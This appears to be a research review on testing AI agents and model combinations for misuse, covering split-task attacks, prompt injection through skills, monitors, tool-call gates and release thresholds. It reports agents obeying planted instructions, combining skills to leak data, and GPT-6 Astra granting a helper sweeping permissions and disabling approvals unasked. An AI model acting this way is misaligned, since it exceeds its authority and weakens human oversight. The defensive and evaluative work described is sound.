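Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, examined monitoring within a single conversation with an agent. On split tasks, most of their monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of harmful conversations while flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones. A 10% false-alarm rate would be hard to manage in a real service. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor with that rate that caught 94% of harmful conversations would still raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each one it caught.

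The monitors also often raised flags at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the harm. The monitors' first flags were well timed in only 14% to 50% of harmful conversations. Most of the rest came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. Monitors also had trouble recognising refusals. Most of those told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had declined at the first harmful step.

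The monitor's performance depended a good deal on what it judged. When it judged the intent behind the whole conversation, it scored an AUC of 0.96 on split tasks but 0.52 on prompt injection, where the harmful instruction comes from outside. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's latest action instead, it scored 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on prompt injection.

These results probably overstate how well monitors would work when a task is split between two models. Pramod and colleagues' monitors could read the entire task, including the harmful steps, because one agent did all of it. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the frontier model's developer would have seen only the harmless part. The benchmark's conversations are also synthetic, with one model writing the agent's messages and simulating the tools. The main results don't include anyone trying to evade the monitors.

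Monitoring an account also depends on the developer knowing which requests belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude from proofs and experiments that monitoring can stop split tasks when a service can link the requests. Otherwise, they conclude, the service needs either further evidence, such as reliable identity checks, or control over how people use the answers.

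### General models that operate biological models

People may also combine a general model with a specialised scientific model, which usually takes expertise to run. The general model might supply that expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that the combination may have capabilities that are not apparent when developers evaluate either model alone.

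In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested the early steps of this combination. They first asked seven general models which specialised biological tool suited a given purpose. They then gave agents built on those models simple exercises with two such tools, and varied the instructions to imitate users with different levels of knowledge.

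Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario. The agents could operate both tools, though most did so unreliably. More detailed instructions did not consistently help. Closed models often refused, or their filters blocked the request, especially when the task carried some risk.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents might lower the expertise a person needs, and that more targeted tests are worthwhile. Their exercises were deliberately simple, and don't show that an agent can design anything dangerous or that a novice would get further with an agent than without one.

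### Whether safety is a property of the model

Better refusals cannot fully solve the problem if a model can contribute to harm by answering harmless questions well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this on general grounds in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), before Jones and colleagues' experiment appeared. One of their examples is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may read like any message about a deadline. The harmful content is in the linked page or attachment, which the model never sees, so the only way for a model to reliably avoid writing phishing emails would be to refuse to write any emails.

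Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They make an exception for material that is harmful in itself, such as child sexual abuse images, and they still see some use in refusal training. They also think that reviewing an account afterwards is much easier than judging a single request, because a reviewer can see hundreds of requests and sometimes the attack itself.

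Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that safeguards sometimes make sense in the model and sometimes around it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either across the board. The later experiments give this reply some support, because refusals made split tasks harder even when they did not prevent them. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the partial questions it received from Brown and colleagues' small model. In the flawed-code experiment, Llama 2 13B often refused its own part, which may be why it did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B in the same pairings. Each refusal can force an attacker to try again or switch models, and extra attempts give a monitor more to notice. However, none of these studies measured how much time or money refusals add to an attack, and anyone with the necessary skill can train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

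Neither side rejects the other's safeguards altogether. They disagree mostly about where to put the effort, and the answer seems to depend on the harm. Email providers have had decades to improve their scanners, so a model that writes a persuasive email adds to a problem that others already work on. Defences outside the model against biological misuse include screening DNA orders, which the Frontier Model Forum says must keep adapting as AI design methods change. When the outside defence is incomplete and the possible harm is very large, a safeguard in the model is worth having even if it stops only some attempts.

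### What a multi-model test should contain

The most important decision is which other models to include in the test. A developer should pair its new model with the strongest open-weight models available, in versions without refusal training, since an attacker can obtain or make those. If the new model is open-weight, the developer should also test it as the weaker model in a pair with other companies' frontier models. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum recommends evaluating general models and specialised tools together, including how well an agent chooses tools and improves its results over repeated attempts.

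Testers should choose tasks that the new model refuses and the partner model fails at, because only these can show what the models can do together that neither does alone. Wherever it is safe, testers should run the output or have experts examine it. They should use a model as judge only after checking its verdicts against the experts'.

Testers need to compare each pair with the two baselines that Jones and colleagues used, plus a third in which the partner works with the best models already on the market. The third baseline helps a developer judge marginal risk by showing what the new release changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 25% to 31%, testers would need roughly 900 attempts with the pair and another 900 with the single model, about three times as many as in the flawed-code experiment.

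Testers should try several ways of dividing the work and let an agent adapt its approach, within a stated budget of time and requests, because a fixed method gives only a lower bound on what a pair of models can do. They should run the test once on the new model without safeguards and once on the full service with its filters and account monitors. They should then report how many split tasks the monitors caught, their false-alarm rate, and whether the alarms came in time. The harmless comparison cases should include honest users' requests for the same parts of those tasks, because otherwise a monitor could score well by blocking an entire subject.

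Someone other than the developer should run at least part of the test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer has little reason to look hard for misuse it cannot fix, because if it found any, it would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that people can use for harm. An outside tester could also repeat the test when a new model comes out that people could combine with the developer's. A harmful task that two models could not complete together in March may be possible in September because another company has released a better open-weight model, even though the developer's model hasn't changed.

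## Testing an agent together with its tools and skills

When a person splits a harmful task between two companies' models, neither company sees the whole task. An agent with several skills is easier to test, because whoever runs it can list all the parts. A tester can find out what the installed skills make possible and, separately, what the agent does with them, and the two results can be very different.

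### How often safe skills form a risky pair

Wang and colleagues built a framework called SkillReact to measure what real skills make possible when combined. They tried to download all 5,128 skills that their program found on ClawHub, a public registry, and got 1,520. A scanner searched each skill's instructions and code for eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and using stored credentials. It then compared each skill with ten forbidden patterns, such as reading files together with sending data. On their own, 869 skills matched a pattern. The other 651 are "safe" only in the sense that they matched none, since nobody showed that they were harmless.

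The scanner next merged the capabilities of every pair of the 651 skills and flagged the pairs that matched a pattern together. One pair can match several patterns, and Wang and colleagues call each match a hit. A human reviewer judged 200 hits, 20 for each pattern, after two language models had given their opinions. The reviewer accepted 39 as real risks. The main figures therefore count different things:

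| What the figure counts | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Skills that match no pattern alone | 651 of 1,520 skills | 42.8% |
| Pairs that match at least one pattern | 47,075 of 211,575 pairs | 22.25% |
| Hits that are real risks, weighted by how common each pattern is | about 14,356 of 78,878 hits | 18.2% |

The 18.2% is a share of hits, so it doesn't mean 18.2% of pairs are risky. Every risky pair has at least one real hit, so the 14,356 real hits can come from at most 14,356 pairs, or 6.78% of all pairs. If each pair's hits were either all real or all false, 4.05% of pairs would be risky. That percentage could be even lower if the real hits are concentrated in a few pairs that match many patterns.

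The raw rate of 22.25% is a ceiling because Wang and colleagues designed the scanner to flag too much. It matches words as well as code, so a skill with "no API keys needed" in its description may count as one that uses credentials. When a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, its agreement with the scanner about which ones read files was barely better than chance. Even when both capabilities are real, there may be no plausible way for them to cause harm together. But the ceiling covers only these ten patterns and pairs from this pool, so it excludes larger combinations and any pair that includes one of the 869 rejected skills, which people can still install.

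The audited rate is also rough. The pattern of reading files and sending data accounts for 43% of all hits, but the reviewer saw only 20 examples of it and accepted two. Accepting one more would have raised the overall rate by about 2 percentage points. The reviewer also saw the language models' opinions first and upheld them in all 159 cases where the models agreed. A second reviewer who hadn't seen those opinions might have reached a different figure.

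A few percent of pairs is still a lot for someone who installs many skills. An agent with 20 skills has 190 pairs, so at a rate of 4.05%, about eight would be risky. This estimate assumes the skills are chosen at random. People choose skills to suit their work, so the real number could be higher or lower.

### Whether the agent acts on the combination

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would carry out one of the forbidden patterns. They gave three Claude models the text of real pairs of skills, let them run commands without asking permission, and directly asked them to download a script from an outside address and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, issued the download command in all 39 trials and also issued the command to run the script in 36. In a more tightly controlled rerun with nine trials per model, Haiku issued both commands every time. Claude Opus 4.7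 issued the download command in eight trials but never the command to run the script, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The researchers counted the models' commands but did not check whether any script ran.

These trials don't show that the skills caused the behaviour. To find out, Wang and colleagues sent the same request to six models from other companies, three times each, and changed only the installed skills.

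| Skills installed | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---:|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Models complied most often when given no skills, and no more often when given the risky pair than when given an unrelated pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that skills determine what an agent can reach, but that whether it acts depends on the model's own disposition.

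The control supports the point about disposition but cannot test the point about reach. The six models had no tools and could only write replies, so the skills could not give them a new ability. The Claude models could already run commands, so they didn't need the skills. A pair of skills should matter more when it gives an agent something new, such as a login to a client's database. A risk assessment that lists only an agent's installed skills leaves out the agent's most powerful tool if it can already run any command.

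The control also used an openly suspicious request, so it doesn't cover an agent that combines its skills harmfully during ordinary work or follows instructions from an outsider.

### Three studies of harm during ordinary work

Three other studies looked at those situations. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) put agents in a mock computer environment with pairs of skills made for the test. *CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents real skills suited to 76 job roles and planted hostile instructions in material the agents would read. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues) gave a planning model 14 business requests and examined the plans it wrote.

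| Study | Where the harm starts | What counted as harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | An ordinary-sounding request | One skill changes the item that another skill found | 33.6% of runs on average, from 0% to 91.5% by model |
| Liu and colleagues | An outsider's hidden instruction | Sensitive material passes through a chain of three skills ("formed"), and the harmful effect then occurs ("completed") | Formed in 13.4% to 64.1% of runs and completed in 12.1% to 45.8%, by model and agent software |
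| Ahad and colleagues | An employee's request | A written plan breaks company policy | 10 of 14 plans |

Xie and colleagues used the strictest definition. One skill could only look things up, and the other could make changes, for example to access permissions or network settings. A run counted only if the change affected the exact item the first skill had found. With only one of the two skills installed, agents did this in 0% to 1.4% of runs on average. The definition almost guarantees that result, because neither skill could do both parts.

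Given the same 150 pairs of skills and a neutral request, Claude Opus 4.5 caused no harm, GPT-5.4 caused harm in 4.4% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 48.1% and DeepSeek-V4 in 91.5%. Telling the agents to use both skills raised the average rate of harm only from 33.6% to 35.9%, so the agents that combined the skills mostly did so without being told to. The increase from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows that a combination of skills that looked fairly safe with one model may be unsafe with its successor.

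A skill can also influence an agent through what it writes. When Xie and colleagues asked agents to install a harmful skill, the agents did so in 1.1% of trials on average, but in 83.9% after another skill, presented as a security review, had endorsed it. However, the review skill was itself faulty, and testing it alone on known harmful packages might reveal that. Another test shows harm from combination more clearly. Ten models approved 15.7% of risky requests after reading unrelated background, but 34.0% after an advisory skill had given an assessment that fell short of formal authorisation. The effect varied widely between models. Kimi-K2's approval rate rose from 47.3% to 88.4%, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly.

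Liu and colleagues used a setting closer to real use. They chose skills from ClawHub's 1,000 most downloaded to match the daily work of people in fields such as medicine, finance and law. They wrote 380 long tasks and made three versions of each, one clean and two with planted instructions. A language model read the log of each run to decide whether a chain had formed and whether it had caused the intended harm, and the researchers checked its decisions. With DeepSeek-V4 on one agent program, chains formed in 64.1% of runs but caused the intended harm in only 45.6% of runs.

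All of these attacks depended on the agent obeying a planted instruction to start the chain. Liu and colleagues didn't try the same instructions on agents without the added skills, the comparison that changed the meaning of SkillReact's results. Their experiment therefore shows that agents with these skills are vulnerable, but not how much of the vulnerability comes from the skills.

The success rate also depended on the length of the skill chain. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V4, attacks through two skills succeeded 35.2% of the time on average. Success rose to 55.4% with three skills and fell to 21.8% with six. Testing only pairs would have missed the most successful attacks, but a tester with a limited budget could reasonably give very long chains a low priority.

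Ahad and colleagues used the most ordinary requests, some of which could have come from employees who meant no harm. One was for a live feed of customer account data that board members could view on their personal devices. The planning model split this into extracting the records, reformatting them and publishing them outside the company. Company policy required approval for the last step, and nobody had obtained it. The study covered only planning, so it doesn't show that agents would have carried out all the steps.

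All 42 steps in the 14 plans passed the two filters that Ahad and colleagues used to decide whether a step looked safe. A third filter flagged 16 of the steps, but it also flagged 7 of 24 harmless ones. When they asked a language model to look for violations within single steps, it found one in every plan. The study is therefore good evidence that simple filters miss policy breaches, but weaker evidence that those breaches were visible only in the plan as a whole.

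### Defences and what they cost

The least demanding defence is to check the combined capabilities whenever someone installs a skill, which takes SkillReact's checker less than a millisecond. If the new skill completes a forbidden pattern, the checker blocks the installation or gives a warning, depending on how serious the pattern is. The main drawback is the time people spend on false alarms, since about four in five hits are not real risks.

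This check also becomes less useful as the collection grows, because it warns only about patterns that the installed skills don't already complete. Once the owner has accepted a skill that reads files alongside one that sends data, adding another skill that sends data produces no new warning for that pattern. Wang and colleagues' checker has a second mode that lists every risky pair involving the new skill, which a careful owner would also need to read.

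Scanners that inspect skills one at a time also help. When Liu and colleagues removed every skill that a scanner flagged, the share of runs in which a chain formed fell from 63.2% to between 31.6% and 40.8%, depending on the scanner. The agents' score on ordinary work was 0.69 without a scanner and between 0.60 and 0.72 with one. The drop in chains casts some doubt on the study's description of the skills as individually safe. The skills had passed the registry's checks, but stricter scanners flagged enough of them to prevent more than a third of the chains.

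Isolation can stop an agent from combining tools that it would otherwise have used together. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that runs before a session starts. Each tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data is, whether the data may leave the organisation and which parts of the network the tool may run in. The check combines the policies by taking the strictest value for each of these settings, and it rejects sets of tools whose policies conflict.

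Schneider and colleagues tried this on 16 policies, which form 120 pairs and 560 triples. The strict mode requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, and it blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode lets tools without that clearance handle sensitive data but still restricts where the data can go. This mode blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures show how many combinations a company would lose, but not how many of those would have caused harm.

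Their scheme also gives a simple case where checking tools in pairs is not enough. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

Another approach attaches the restrictions to the data. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each piece of data a list of permitted destinations. When an agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists. A summary that draws on both a confidential contract and a public web page could therefore go only where the contract could go. This lets the agent do more than it could if a pair of tools were banned outright, but it covers only data movements that the software can observe, and it relies on accurate descriptions of the tools.

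A reviewer can also examine an agent's whole plan before the agent acts. Ahad and colleagues used a language model as the reviewer, and it flagged all 10 plans they counted as harmful and none of the 8 harmless ones. The perfect detection rate is partly circular, because a plan counted as harmful only if this same reviewer had flagged it. Fixed rules about where data may go are a fairer test because they played no part in that definition. They flagged 9 of the 10 harmful plans and none of the harmless ones. Eight harmless plans are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless plans would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the eight.

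The largest reported reduction in attackers' success comes from the interaction-barrier shield in *Unsafe Only in Combination*, which checks tool calls while the agent works. The shield assigns weights to dangerous combinations of capabilities. For example, a message from a stranger, a private database and a tool that sends data may each be useful, but together they allow a leak. When a tool call would create such a combination, the shield looks for the least disruptive change that makes the call safe. Across three sets of tests with planted instructions, it reduced the attackers' success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%. The paper also reports that agents completed more of their useful work with this shield than with defences based on tracking data flows.

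With a success rate of 1.18% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. An attacker who knew about the shield might also succeed more often than the attacks in the tests did.

Attack rates alone can make a defence look better than it is, because an agent that refuses every task never causes harm. Comparing defences therefore requires knowing both how often agents complete a task and how often they complete it safely. *The Verifier Tax*, by Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, reports these two figures separately.

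### Re-testing after a change

An agent's owner may add a skill, tighten a permission or switch to a new model, and repeating every test after each change is expensive. Zhao and colleagues' AGENT-RISK framework establishes when logs of earlier runs can replace new tests. It is mainly for changes to the gate that controls the agent's tool calls. A second model, the monitor, scores the risk of each call, and the gate uses the score to allow the call, end the run, or refuse the call and let the agent try something else.

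To replay a logged run, a program applies the new gate to the recorded scores until it reaches a call that the new gate would treat differently. If there is no such call, the logged outcome stands. If the new gate would end the run there, the log covers everything up to that point, and the owner decides how to count the rest, perhaps as a failed task with no further harm. If the agent would carry on after a refusal, the log does not record what it would do next. The owner can then restore a saved copy of the agent's workspace and run the agent from there, or accept a range from the best possible outcome to the worst.

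Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented run of four tool calls, which the monitor scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The old gate allowed all four, while the new gate acts on any score above 0.94. The log is still accurate for the first two calls, which both gates allow, but the new gate acts on the third.

Suppose the new gate would end the run there, but the log records only that the run caused harm. If the second call caused the harm, the gate would act too late and the run would still count as harmful. If the fourth call caused it, the gate would prevent the harm by stopping the run before that call. Nobody can tell which call was responsible unless the log records when the harm occurred.

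Now suppose the gate refuses the third call and lets the agent try again. The logged fourth call no longer shows what the agent would do next, because the agent made it after the third had succeeded. After a refusal, the agent might give up, find a harmless alternative or do something worse. Unless one of the first two calls already caused harm, the outcome is unknown, and only a new run from just before the third call can show what the agent tends to do.

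In a test with 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues used complete logs, which showed when harm occurred, to conclude with 95% confidence that a gate that ends runs would leave harm in at most 6.4% of them. Without the timing, they could only put the limit at 15.9%.

Their largest experiment used 7,200 logged runs of an open-weight model in a sandbox, where harm meant breaking the sandbox's policy. They considered two new gates that let the agent try again after a refusal. They decided in advance to approve a gate if they could show with 95% confidence that harm occurred in at most 25% of runs and that the agent succeeded in at least 37%.

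| | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs in which the gate would act | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, with reruns where needed | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in a live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

Zhao and colleagues could not settle either case from the log alone. The stricter gate was never triggered in 4,271 runs, 387 of which were harmful. In another 92, it was triggered only at the last step, when the agent had no chance to try again, and 23 of those had already caused harm. They reran the remaining 2,837 from saved workspaces, and 730 turned out harmful. In total, 1,140 of the 7,200 runs (15.8%) were harmful under the stricter gate.

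Treating each refusal as the end of the run gave harm rates of 24.5% and 10.0%. These were too low because agents sometimes caused harm when they tried again. Anyone relying on these rates would have approved the looser gate, which failed the live test.

The reruns needed 31,706 calls to the agent, 15% of the calls used to test both gates live on every run. A smaller live test that would reach the right decisions nine times in ten would still have needed about twice as many calls as the reruns. The saving depends on already having the log, which took 102,779 calls to produce. A company whose agent is already in use has such logs if it has recorded enough detail and saved the workspaces.

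Replay helps little when the model changes. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, even with the same inputs, so the owner would have to test the new model from the beginning. Zhao and colleagues did not test adding a skill, but that is probably more like changing the model than changing the gate. An agent reads the descriptions of its skills, so a new description may alter its behaviour from the first step. Just telling an agent about a gate that ends runs raised the share of runs that the gate ended from 38% to 45%. Replay also assumes that the agent isn't trying to evade oversight.

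### A procedure for testing an agent with its skills

The following steps suit an organisation that runs an agent, or a developer that sells one with skills included. A developer of a single skill can follow them only for the combinations that the skill's users are most likely to install.

1. List the permissions. For each tool and skill, including those built into the agent, record what it can read, change, send and run, which credentials it uses, what it remembers and which actions need a person's approval. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a standard format for such a list. Their program for comparing two versions identified all 33 changes that they had planted, such as a wider permission or a missing approval step. It can find only changes that someone has entered in the list, so the owner should generate the list from the agent's actual settings where possible.

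2. Check the union. Merge all the permissions and compare the result with a list of forbidden combinations. Check the whole set as well as each pair, for the reason that the three network zones illustrate. A person should review what the check flags and remove or isolate any skill that the agent doesn't need.

3. Run the likely and the worst combinations. The likely ones come from usage logs or, as in Liu and colleagues' study, from the skills that people in a given job would install. To find the worst ones, work back from the most damaging outcomes. Test each combination in a sandbox with ordinary requests, openly harmful requests and planted instructions, and count actual changes to the sandbox. Then repeat the tests with no added skills and with some of the skills removed. *CoSA* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind in 60 tasks, running each with all the skills it needs and again with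 only one. Repeat the tests for every model that users can choose, and run each important case many times. Even 300 independent runs without harm show only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%.

4. Record what was not tested. Name the combinations, models, chain lengths and kinds of attack that the tests left out, along with the version of every component that they included. State which changes will require new tests. A new model requires all of them again, and a new skill requires at least those for the combinations that include it. For a stricter gate that ends runs, replaying the logs may be enough if they show when each harm occurred.

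## Setting a standard for release and judging the added risk

A developer deciding whether to release a component has to compare the risk after the release with the risk before it, and choose how much added risk to accept. Test results alone aren't enough to make this decision, because a pair of models that completes 43% of a set of harmful tasks may be a serious new danger, or may add little to what people can already do with products on the market.

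### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper about publishing model weights, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk with the release minus the risk without it. They reviewed studies of misuse and found too little evidence to say how much open models added to existing risks.

Their procedure has six steps. The assessor names the threat, establishes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, gathers evidence of the risk the release would add, asks how easily others could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

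The definition extends to combinations. Let *E* be the set of components that people can already get, and *R*(*E*) the risk when they can combine them freely. Releasing a new component *c* then adds a risk of *R*(*E* ∪ {*c*}) − *R*(*E*). A developer that tests *c* only by itself measures neither term.

The flawed-code experiment by Jones and colleagues provides numbers for an example. Suppose Claude 3 Opus is awaiting release, and the proxy for risk is the highest success rate they measured for any single model or pair of models.

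| Models already available | Best success rate before Opus | Best success rate after Opus | Added by Opus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet | 39.3% | 42.7% | 3.4 points |
| Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 49.7% | 24.4 points |

Opus makes a large difference if attackers have only Llama, but withholding it would deny them very little if they can already pair Llama with Claude 3 Sonnet, a less capable model from the same company. The 3.4-point difference there is also small enough to be due to chance. The last row has no other frontier model, but Mixtral alone can already write flawed code a quarter of the time, so using Llama alone as the baseline exaggerates what Opus adds.

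The method's main strength is that it measures what the developer's decision would change. Llama and Opus together score 42.7% in both of the first two rows, but the case for withholding Opus is much stronger in the first.

The risk depends on the success rate, how many people try, and how much harm each success does. Suppose 100 people would try with Sonnet, but 200 would try with Opus because it requires less skill. The expected number of successes would rise from about 39 to 85, even though the success rate rose by only 3.4 points.

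### Small additions and the choice of baseline

Many small additions can sum to a large one. Starting from Llama alone, Sonnet adds 36.0 points to the success rate and Opus another 3.4, for a total of 39.4. Each addition is measured from the level the previous release reached, so the additions sum to the full rise since the start. If ten developers each release a model that adds 4 points, and each accepts any addition below 5, all ten will approve their releases and the success rate will rise by 40 points.

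The risk a model appears to add also depends on the order of release. If Opus had come first, it would have added all 39.4 points and Sonnet would have added nothing, because attackers would have kept using the better pair. Anthropic actually released both models on the same day in March 2024, so it could have made either one look almost harmless by treating the other as already available. A developer should therefore count models released together as a single addition, and should not treat its own recent hosted models as already available when judging the risk added by the next one.

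A fixed baseline prevents total risk from rising unnoticed through a series of small increases. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its decisions about severe risks, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological threats to the help available from 2021 tools. Ten small increases since 2021 would count as one large increase. But a fixed baseline cannot show whether withholding the tenth model would protect anyone, since the first nine are already out. A developer therefore needs to compare a model with what is already available to judge its own release decision, and with the fixed baseline to see how far total risk has moved.

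The same version of the framework also says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This rule makes more sense when the other system is an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it after release. A developer that hosts its own model may improve its safeguards later, which would remove the reason for the adjustment.

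### Capability thresholds

Developers usually make these decisions with capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two thresholds. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and models that reach Critical also need them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known biological weapons and help with new ones, and it used this distinction in its verdict on Mythos 5.1.

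OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a developer can use test scores to judge a model's risk. The High level in biology means roughly that a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge and set an indicative threshold for each from experts' scores. Astra refused some questions, which could understate its ability, so OpenAI also calculated scores that counted refusals as correct.

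| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge usually gained through practice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds with the adjustment and two without it. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, but acknowledged that studies of people working in laboratories might change its conclusion.

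To test whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI gave it four biological prediction tests, and it scored below the threshold on each. OpenAI described three of the thresholds as difficult to set, and based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The finding that Astra was below Critical in biology therefore depends partly on judgement.

Thresholds have an advantage over a moving baseline because a model's score doesn't fall when a rival releases a similar model. However, a threshold applied to one model can miss a combination. Suppose the limit is 50 on some scale of dangerous ability, and two companies' models score 40 each but 55 together. Each model is under the limit, so both could be released.

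A model's risk rating can also depend on the tools and access it has during testing. In its summary of the Critical finding for cybersecurity, OpenAI says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are additional agents that handle parts of a job. With these, Astra produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in a laboratory. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra without public internet access and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The targets differed, so the additional tools and agents may not explain the different results. But an assessor who had seen only Irregular's tests might have rated Astra below Critical.

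### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is tolerable in a particular use. Engineers have long written them for hazardous systems such as nuclear plants. Developers use thresholds to decide when an AI system needs more protection, and they must show in the safety case that the protection is enough.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer might make that a system is safe. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause the harm, that controls prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy even though it is capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first two are the most useful against deliberate misuse, because a trustworthy model can still give a harmless answer that someone puts to harmful use.

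The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case when a model reaches a critical level for misuse, and a company governance body must approve the safety case before general release. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now publishes risk reports that assess capabilities, threats and safeguards together. OpenAI writes an internal safeguards report. Its Safety Advisory Group uses the report to make a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decide. The public sees only a summary, because the full report contains details that could help attackers.

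A safety case for a model that people will combine with others needs at least one claim that a case for an isolated model does not. For example, a developer might argue that its model cannot complete a certain harmful task alone, that it cannot do so when combined with the best other components available, and that account monitoring would catch attempts in time. Tests can support the second claim only for the combinations that the testers tried. If the developer states that claim explicitly, a reviewer can ask which other models the testers used and whether they removed those models' refusal training.

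The safety case should also name the other components it assumes and state which new releases would require another review, because a stronger partner model could make the second claim false. The developer of a hosted model can restrict access if a review fails. This isn't possible once a model's weights are open, so the safety case for an open-weight model has to cover future partner models from the start, and it cannot rely on account monitoring.

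### Combinations in the GPT-6 Astra tests

Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Several tests in the system card combined Astra with other things. The table gives results for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol where OpenAI reported them.

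| Combined with | Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace software | Difficult tasks in email, browsers and other applications | Unintended outcomes in 3.0% of cases | 8.0% |
| Hostile content reached through tools | 1,810 planted instructions, with up to 15 attempts in each scenario | Estimated attack success of 8.5% | 27.0% |
| Messages from unknown agents | A simulated message board that urged improper actions | Engaged in 27% of runs and obeyed in none | Engaged in 84% and obeyed in 52% |
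| Other developers' biological models | Predicting mutations in viruses that infect bacteria | Best score of 12.58, against a threshold of 9.40 (lower is better) | 11.35 |

The workplace test shows why an average can hide the combination that matters most, which is access to private data together with a way to send it. By default, Astra follows a policy that tells it when to ask for the user's approval. The policy reduced its rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but did not reduce its rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The tasks were deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

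OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing software tests. Astra allowed the helper to take every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. Nobody had asked for such broad permissions, so Astra created this risky combination itself.

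In late September, OpenAI added tests of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, use connected tools and often hand work to subagents. The dots resisted all 16,600 hostile emails in one simulation. They did less well at keeping the limits of different jobs separate. When the number of tasks between the first and last job rose from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate breach of scope rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, although none had severe consequences. These tests are valuable because they cover the product people will use, including its memory of earlier work.

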